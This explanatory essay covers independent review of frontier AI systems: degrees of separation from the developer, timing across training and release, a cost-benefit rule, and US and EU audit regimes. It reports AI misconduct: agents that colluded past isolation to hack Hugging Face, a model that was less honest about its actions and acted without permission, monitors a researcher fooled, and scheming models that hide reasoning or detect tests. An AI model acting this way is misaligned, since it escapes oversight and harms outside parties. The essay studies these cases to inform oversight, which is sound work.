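# When AI Systems Should Be Reviewed by Parties Separate from Their Developers

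## What makes a reviewer separate from the developer

A company that builds an AI system normally tests it before releasing it. Its staff measure what the system can do, look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour and write up the results, and someone in the company decides whether to go ahead. Separate review, also called principal-separated review, adds an examination by someone who answers to a different principal from the people who built the system. A principal is the person or body whose instructions and interests someone acts on, such as an employer, a client or a public authority.

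Drug makers, airlines and listed companies have been subject to outside checks for decades, and many of those checks followed a disaster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed more than 100 people. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders themselves pressed for the American Air Commerce Act of 1926. They thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety rules. The paper proposes a comparable practice of outside review for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the paper, no such practice existed as of December 2025. Outside evaluators worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and most had no more access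 to a system than an ordinary user.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Review is the broadest term and covers any examination that informs a decision about a system. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it spent on training. An outsider with a customer account can partly evaluate a chatbot, but needs the company's records to verify the training figure.

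An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) follow business accounting and use "audit" more narrowly, for a check on outcomes, mostly after a system is in use and with some prospect of blame. They prefer "assurance" for a more constructive examination that covers a system's whole life, including the process of building it. Brundage and colleagues call both "audit", so the two papers differ more in vocabulary than in what they recommend reviewers do.

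### From training to open weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A reviewer who can test several checkpoints can see an ability appear over the course of training, which a test of the finished model would not show. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

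The developer's own staff are often the first people to use an AI system. This is called internal deployment, and the public may not know about it. The developer may then release the system to selected customers, and later to the general public through an app or a programming interface. In all these cases, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and can change or withdraw the system. If the developer instead publishes the weights, which is called an open-weights release, anyone can download them and no one can recall them afterwards.

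Developers keep changing models and the software around them after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A reviewer's conclusion therefore applies to one version of a system under stated conditions.

### Degrees of separation

Most employees answer to several levels of management. An engineer, for example, answers to a team manager, who answers to a head of division, who answers to the chief executive. Two people in the same company are separate only up to the level where their lines of command meet. Who can dismiss them, set their pay and decide what they publish shows where that level is. Company charters, contracts and statutes vary, so the entries below describe the usual case.

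| Reviewer | Who can dismiss the reviewer | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the same team | The team's manager | The developer | The developer |
| Another team in the firm | That team's head, and the chief executive above both teams | The developer | The developer |
| Committee of the board | The full board, which shareholders elect | The developer | The board, or management on its behalf |
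| Paid outside firm | The developer, by ending the contract or not renewing it | The developer | Whoever the contract names, often with a say for the developer |
| Unpaid outside body | Its own governing body; the developer can only withdraw access | Its own funders | The body itself, unless it accepted restrictions in return for access |
| Public authority | The government, under the law that set it up | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | The authority, within secrecy laws |

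Another team in the firm can carry out internal independent review if its members did not build the system and do not report to those who did. Management still decides whether to act on the findings. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, says that the effect of an internal evaluation depends on how it circulates within the organisation and how much managers care about it. A board committee has more authority because directors can question the chief executive, but they seldom test a model themselves and must rely on what staff or hired experts tell them. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so they have more reason to worry about a scandal or a lawsuit than about harm that falls entirely on people outside it.

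An outside firm has a separate chain of command from the developer, but the two still have financial ties. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. An unpaid body avoids that pressure but faces another, because it depends on the developer's goodwill for any access beyond what the public has. If it tests only the public product, it can usually publish what it likes, but the developer doesn't have to show it anything more.

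A public authority is the most separate of the six when a statute lets it demand documents. Without that power, it is closer to the unpaid body. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, but at the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues described participation in outside assessment as voluntary. They do not want governments to do most of the auditing, because they think agencies struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and that giving the whole task to the state would concentrate power over AI in one institution. They favour private auditors under public supervision, with governments setting minimum requirements and punishing negligent work.

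The table does not cover reviews between competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and neither company can dismiss the other's staff. The reviewers were separate from the developers, but they worked for a competitor. Having a different principal removes the developer's control over a reviewer, but the new principal may have interests of its own.

### Why separation helps, and what it costs

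A developer wants a capable model soon, but must also judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. This conflict matters even if nobody lies. NTIA makes the milder claim that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as the worst case, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

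Even honest developers can have shared blind spots. A team that has worked on one system for a year tends to agree about where it might fail. Organisational psychologists call the stronger form of this groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves and collectively explain warnings away. A newcomer may still ask questions the team has stopped asking. The British and American government testers identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release, which is some evidence that newcomers help. However, extra hours or specialist skill might have turned up the same faults without any difference in outlook.

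Even if developers always reported their results honestly, outsiders could not check some of their claims. Developers withhold some details for good reason, because a full account of how a model's safeguards against weapons misuse work would help people break them. Other claims concern systems that run only inside the company. Customers, insurers and legislators have to take such claims on trust unless a reviewer they believe can inspect the material in confidence and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors routinely do.

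These problems call for different amounts of separation. A colleague on another team can help a good deal with shared blind spots, but less with the conflict of interest, since both employees' salaries depend on the company's success. That colleague's review does almost nothing for the customer, who sees both employees as the same firm.

Separate reviewers know less about a system than its developers do. The people who trained a model know which tests they ran in a hurry and which results surprised them, and little of that reaches a written report. Kim and colleagues note that external auditors may lack critical data, while internal ones may have a conflict of interest. Outsiders with a partial view are also prone to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, or treating one component as though it represented the whole system. For example, a reviewer might test a model thoroughly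 but miss that the company's weak security makes it easy to steal.

Many people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them, so strictly barring them could leave too few qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical brief, but would bar anyone with a direct stake in the company from leading the audit. Deeper access can give outside reviewers some of the knowledge lost by excluding insiders, as can working for a period inside the developer's premises or systems as embedded evaluators.

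Industry groups told NTIA that firms forced to publish their self-assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly. The groups had an interest in saying so, but the worry is plausible, and it is one reason to keep candid internal review alongside external review.

### Outside the team or outside the firm

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows a company to use its own employees as reviewers. One of the outcomes it lists, MEASURE 1.3, is that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's "front-line developers", or both. NIST says independent review can reduce internal bias and potential conflicts of interest. The agency also considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those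 who verify and validate it.

BSA, a software trade association, has taken up the internal option. It matches MEASURE 1.3 to an arrangement in which one firm's product, compliance and governance teams divide risk management.

Taken alone, the phrase "front-line developers" is a weak standard, because it excludes the person who wrote the code but not a close colleague who reports to the same manager. NIST and NTIA both want reviewers to have some power as well as some distance from the system's development. NIST's companion advice, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.3*, is to use separate testing teams and to check that reviewers have enough independence, stature and resources. NTIA would have auditors ask whether a company has internal review by a "sufficiently empowered" decision-maker with no direct part in developing or operating the system.

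MEASURE 1.3 also concerns assessments, not the final decision. Under MANAGE 1.1, an organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed, and NIST names no independent participant in that decision. The first draft came closer to naming one. According to comments that BSA filed on it, an independent third party or experts who were not front-line developers would "ideally" judge whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks. NIST is now revising the framework, according to the agency's web page for the *Executive Summary* (2023).

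Brundage and colleagues argue that an internal audit department is not independent enough to give credible assurance by itself, even if the company calls it independent. The same department could qualify as a third party under Kim and colleagues' definition, which covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The dispute is partly about audience. NIST wrote for organisations that want to manage their own risks, and a competent colleague with a different manager can help with that. Such a colleague cannot settle the matter for the readers Brundage and colleagues had in mind, who have to decide whether to believe the organisation. Internal and external review can also be combined. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) treats internal assessments as material for outsiders to verify, and suggests that external evaluation may be necessary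 for the riskiest systems.

### One chatbot, three reviewers

Suppose a company has built a chatbot and plans to tell customers that it refuses 99 per cent of requests for help making a poison.

The engineer who built the refusal mechanism also tests it. She knows that many of the test requests closely resemble examples from the training data, so the result overstates how well the mechanism works. She can tell her manager, who sets her bonus and wants to launch on Monday, but she is not free to tell customers unless whistleblower law protects her.

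A colleague in the security department receives the same files, writes fresh requests, and gets a refusal rate of 91 per cent. Because he reports to the head of security, he can make a written recommendation for a delay without asking the engineer's manager. If the two departments disagree, the chief executive settles it. The company decides whether to tell customers about the lower figure.

The outside auditor's contract gives her the model and the test results but not the training data. She too finds that the chatbot refuses 91 per cent of new requests, but she cannot tell why the company's figure was higher. With the training data, she could have found the overlap that the engineer knew about from the start. If the contract lets her publish, she can tell customers that the claim failed. If the developer must approve her text, she may only be able to decline to endorse the claim, and her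 firm may be hoping for next year's contract.

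## At which stage of development or release a review should come

The auditor in the chatbot example arrived when the product was finished. She could delay the launch or refuse to endorse the company's claim, but training was over, and the company's staff might have been using the model for months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The developers whose policies it compared also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but that intention does not settle when an outside review should take place.

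### What a reviewer can still change

Before a large training run, the developer can still change almost all of its plans. A reviewer can question the choice of training data, the size of the run, the security of the machines and the isolation of the training environment. The developer has spent money on staff and chips, but it can put both to other uses. But no model exists yet, so the reviewer has to judge plans and forecasts, mostly by looking at earlier or smaller models.

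Once training is under way, the developer can stop, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair a faulty training task, but it cannot recover the computing time already used. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes training as much less reversible than serving a model to customers. A developer can end the misuse of a service by shutting it down, but the weights produced in training can still be stolen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the company's "Critical" level of capability, regardless of its release plans.

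A model deployed internally does real work and often has access to the company's code. Before deployment, a reviewer can ask for limits on who uses the model, which tools it can reach and which of its actions go unlogged. Afterwards, the developer can withdraw the model but may struggle to trace all the code it has written or the training data it has produced for a successor. OpenAI returned one model to internal use after testing a new monitoring system on replays of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. Formal risk processes don't always cover internal deployment. The process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only in some cases.

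In a limited release, the developer knows who its customers are and can learn from how they use the system. A reviewer can examine that use before the developer admits more customers. The developer can cut off any customer, but it can't take back what that customer has already learned or built.

A review just before general release can still stop a product before many more people rely on it and withdrawing it costs far more. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. The model was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it lost one product rather than its whole investment.

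The reviewer of an open-weights model has to finish before the developer publishes the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version afterwards, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. The developer can't monitor them or stop them from training away the model's refusals.

A material change after release is usually easier to reverse, because the developer still has the previous version. Deciding which changes count as material is hard. The UK AI Security Institute's examples include connecting a model to web search, adapting it to a specialised field, lengthening the text it can handle at once, and letting customers train it further. The institute would also test again after advances in outside research, which can make an unchanged model more capable.

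Even after an incident has caused harm, a reviewer can establish what happened and whether the proposed repairs would prevent a repeat. METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry of that kind could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Speed also matters because logs expire and engineers change the systems that failed.

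### A rule for choosing between them

Outside review at all eight points would be expensive, and there are few qualified reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, or when the developer is trying a new kind of safeguard. Statutes set thresholds of their own. Behind any such threshold lies a comparison of costs and benefits, which a simple rule makes explicit. Separate review is worth requiring at a given stage when

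p × d × L > C + D

where:

- p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw at that stage;
- d is the added chance that separate review gets the flaw caught and fixed, beyond what the developer's own checks would achieve;
- L is the loss if the flaw stays in place;
- C is the cost of the review;
- D is the cost of the delay that the review causes.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.02, d is 0.3, and the review and the delay together cost $2 million. If the flaw would cause a loss of $500 million, the expected benefit of review is 0.02 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $3 million, so review is worth requiring. If the loss would be $50 million, the expected benefit is only $0.3 million, and review isn't worth requiring. The expected benefit equals the cost when the loss is about $333 million.

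The terms change from stage to stage. The value of d tends to fall as development goes on, because a reviewer who finds a faulty training task in the second week can have it removed, but one who finds it the day before launch may get only a filter on the model's answers. L includes only losses that have yet to occur. Delay does little harm if the review runs alongside training, but a great deal if a finished product is waiting for it. If an early review has removed some flaws, p is lower at the next review, so a second review adds less than the first.

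Publishing the weights raises L because the developer can no longer stop the damage by withdrawing the model. If a flaw does $10 million of damage a week and the developer withdraws a hosted model after five weeks, the loss is $50 million, and on the other numbers above review is not worth its cost. If the weights are public, the damage can continue for a year and reach $520 million. The expected benefit of review is then about $3.1 million, which makes it worth its cost. The weekly damage might fall as people move to newer models, or rise as more people learn about the flaw. Theft can have much the same effect as publication, so L for an unreleased model depends partly on how well the developer guards it.

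The rule is weakest on p, because there is no long record of frontier models from which to count serious flaws. With a loss of $500 million and the other numbers unchanged, review pays for itself if p is above about 1.3 per cent. Someone who believes that p lies between 0.1 and 5 per cent gets an expected benefit of between $150,000 and $7.5 million, which is too wide a range to show whether review is worth its cost. A regulator could instead require a developer that wants to avoid review to show that p is below 1.3 per cent. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the system.

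A developer that applies the rule to itself will also tend to leave out losses that fall on other people. If it expects to pay only a tenth of a $500 million loss, through lawsuits and lost business, it will put $50 million into the formula and skip a review that the public would want. This is the main reason to have someone else apply the rule. When L includes a catastrophe that nobody can sensibly price, the rule no longer helps to choose between stages, because almost any value of p justifies review at all of them.

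### Whether testing the finished model comes too late

Testing just before release makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, where the main danger is to the customer. METR argued in a January 2025 essay that powerful AI models differ because they can harm outsiders before they have any customers. Someone might steal the weights, employees might secretly misuse the model, or the model itself might pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. A test just before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent misconduct that has already happened. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where the law requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product.

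METR still considered pre-release tests necessary to guard against misuse by customers. It wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also thought independent experts should scrutinise the precautions.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, gives a different reason for starting early. Apollo Research worries that later training could hide a problem that was visible at an earlier checkpoint. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a finished model could escape detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure for testers to follow. Detection is even harder if the model can tell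 when it is being tested.

The developer's own repairs can also hide evidence of a problem. Suppose engineers notice alarming statements in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples with more acceptable reasoning. Apollo Research thinks each repair may be sensible, but that many repairs together are hard to distinguish from training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Someone who tests only the final version sees the acceptable reasoning but not the training that produced it. Apollo Research therefore wants reviewers to see a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

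METR's argument is stronger than Apollo Research's, because theft and misuse by staff are familiar dangers that can occur before release whatever the model's motives. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside artificial conditions. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Its more modest case for building up experience now holds even if scheming turns out to be rare.

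The argument against early review is that it would require giving outsiders access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and that its findings would soon go out of date. Apollo Research concedes that even with perfect access, nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming. Training also continues after the reviewer has left, so a clean result in the third week is weak evidence about the model in the tenth.

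Bad results from an early review stay useful for longer than good ones. If a reviewer discovers in the third week of training that a grading program has been rewarding the wrong behaviour, the developer can fix the program and look for its effects, however much the model changes later. Early review is therefore better for finding faults than for clearing a model for release, and it can't replace a check of the version people will use. Apollo Research expects early review to cause little delay, since the assessors can work while training continues. That would keep D low, but C might still be high because the work requires scarce experts and a secure place to examine the material.

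### Reviewing the company at intervals

Findings about a single model go out of date when the next model arrives. METR's alternative is to examine the company periodically, including whatever models it is using at the time. It published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, after an assessment in February and March.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used AI internally. It wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside a developer. METR defines this as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

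METR divided the problem into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It measured ability with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks. Its evidence on motive came from published incidents, incidents that the companies reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It assessed the safeguards using information from the companies about their monitoring, and a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that watches the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's own notes.

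METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months. METR says its unusual access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. It also considers periodic assessment much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public release. These are METR's judgements of its own project, written for its funders, but the breadth of the material supports them, because no test of a single model would have covered how four companies used and monitored their agents.

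Reviewing at fixed intervals also leaves gaps. The most serious incident of 2026 happened in July, after one METR exercise had ended and before the next, which ran from August to October.

### The Hugging Face incident and its investigation

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to communicate, and hundreds of them took part in the attack over several days.

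About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A review tied to release would not have covered that model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. METR had published an evaluation of it on 26 June, less than two weeks before the test began. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so the system that misbehaved differed somewhat from the one customers used.

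OpenAI let three outside investigators study what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, another non-profit safety organisation, worked under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

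The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits that ended on 16 August. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the last visit, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR says the later visits led it to revise and expand the report significantly. If the work had stopped after two days, its conclusions would have rested on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

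METR also reports that its team could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had to request data because it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

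The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, cited this reliance on AI and the short initial visit as reasons to doubt that the study was complete. It also criticised the terms on which OpenAI agreed in November to admit four outside assessors.

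METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, although they stand by its conclusions. A law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove much of that pressure.

Even so, the public had a detailed outside account on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. That is quick for an event of this size, and most of the account's facts could only have come from someone with access to the records. The account did not explain how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. In October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected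 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Safety cases before training

After the incident, OpenAI moved its own checks to an earlier stage. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and research delays. The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The simple rule above leaves out the expense and delay of such repairs, which a fuller version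 would subtract from the loss that review prevents.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Around the same time, OpenAI proposed preparing something close to a safety case before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested that developers use such arguments when deciding whether to train AI systems as well as whether to deploy them.

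One argument that Clymer and colleagues discuss is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Before training, that argument depends on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If the forecast is uncertain, the developer has to rely more on showing that it can contain the model, monitor it and stop the run. OpenAI's proposal covers those points, as well as how the training tasks are designed and how the model's behaviour is measured. Under the proposal, staff can record dissent before a run, and the company investigates incidents and publishes accounts of them afterwards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

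As thezvi summarises the proposal, OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve a run, and nobody outside the company would have to agree. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers, and doubts that even the full set of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This puts checks at roughly the points METR asked for in January 2025. These reviews are still internal, but a written safety case would give an outside reviewer something specific to test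 if OpenAI admitted one at that stage.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over what it did before release. His office alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

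IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the suit. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that unsafe training and testing amounted to a public nuisance, a harm to a considerable number of people that outweighs the social value of the activity. The complaint also says OpenAI reported to Bonta's office more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, though these cases come from the company's own account and are not confirmed attacks.

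OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If the state won, developers would have to count more of the harm to outsiders as their own loss, including harm from training and testing as well as from released products. The size of the effect would depend on the remedy. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is a tenth of the cost of review in the example above and would hardly change a developer's calculation. The state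 also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost the company far more.

In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. Such an order would make outside approval a condition of developing the system. According to thezvi, some commentators doubt the order would survive a First Amendment challenge.

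## How law and company policy tie outside review to risk

Florida's request concerns one company, but a legislature has to write rules for companies it cannot name in advance. It cannot know the chance of a flaw or the size of the loss, so it picks something it can measure and hopes that this rises with the risk. Existing and proposed rules use four such measures: the developer's size, the computing power used in training, the capabilities found in tests, and the area in which people use the system.

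### What each yardstick misses

A developer's size is the easiest criterion to check, because the figures are in its accounts. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This spares small firms a heavy cost, but revenue can lag far behind capability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Congress has not passed, counts a developer as "large" only if it has both taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A new company that had spent $3 billion on training and sold $40 million of services would escape the bill's audit, however capable its model was.

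A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. The usual approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). The three state laws on frontier developers and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A model that uses one trillion parameters on each of 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and is over the threshold, though the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

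Better training methods cause a larger problem, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act counts later rounds of training towards the total, but it doesn't mention the computing power used for a larger model whose answers a smaller one is trained to imitate. It also lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it.

Measured capability is the most direct indicator of danger, and company policies tend to use it. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, depends on what a model can do, whatever it cost to train. However, capability can't be measured before training, and the developer usually does the measuring. The developer therefore largely decides whether its own model needs outside review, and half-hearted testing can make a dangerous model look harmless.

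Rules based on the area of use cover systems that the other criteria miss. A simple program that ranks job applicants needs little computing power but can wrongly exclude thousands of people. However, these rules depend on how customers use a system. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and the EU's list of high-risk uses does not include a developer's own tests.

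The audit duties for frontier developers apply only to those that meet both a size threshold and a compute threshold. Requiring only one would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also send scarce reviewers to companies whose systems pose little risk.

### The main regimes in December 2026

A notified body (first row of the table) is a testing organisation, often a private firm, that an EU government has approved to assess products.

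| Regime | Covers | Trigger | Reviewer | How often | What a bad finding can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses or regulated products | Sale in the EU, or a substantial change | The provider itself for most listed uses; a notified body for many products and some biometric systems | Before sale and after a substantial change | Sale in the EU | Law; these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
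| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The signatory's assessment of those risks | Independent external evaluators, with exemptions | With the model's risk assessment | Release, if the signatory or the European Commission acts on it | In operation; signing is voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Size and compute | Independent third party | Yearly | Nothing directly; the state can seek fines | Signed; audits start in January 2028 |
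| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | An auditor's application to the state | A state-designated verifier, if a developer hires one | No fixed schedule for developers | Nothing | Signed; SB 813's criteria are due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None for an outside audit | None required | – | – | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | "High-impact" use | An independent reviewer, who may work for the agency | Before use, with later updates | The agency's use of the system | In force |
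| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Use of an automated hiring or promotion tool | Independent auditor | Yearly | Nothing; only a missing audit bars use | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Size and compute | Independent third party | Yearly | Nothing directly; the government can seek fines and court orders | Bill, not law |
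| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Size and compute | Federally licensed verifier | At least every six months | Development, internal use or release, through an emergency order | Bill, not law |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | First release or a substantial modification | National Security Agency (NSA) | Each time | Release | Bill, not law |
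| White House Accord | Six companies | Signature | External auditor and a board committee | First dates only | Nothing in law | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | Anthropic | Certain risk reports | Outside experts | With each such report | Nothing automatically | Company policy |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers that agree to testing | Usually a coming release | Government staff | By agreement | Nothing without the developer's consent | Voluntary |

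### Self-assessment and outside assessment in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk if it is used in a listed area, such as hiring, education, credit or policing, or if it is used in a product that already needs an outside assessment under another EU safety law, as many medical devices do. The provider then either checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act and declares that it complies, or has a notified body examine them and issue a certificate, without which it cannot sell the system.

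Most of the listed uses take the first route. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product, and no outsider has to examine it before the first sale. The exception is biometric systems such as face recognition, whose providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. Products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. The "high-risk" label therefore adds many duties but relatively little outside review.

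None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and 2 August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready. Without those standards, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would have needed a notified body.

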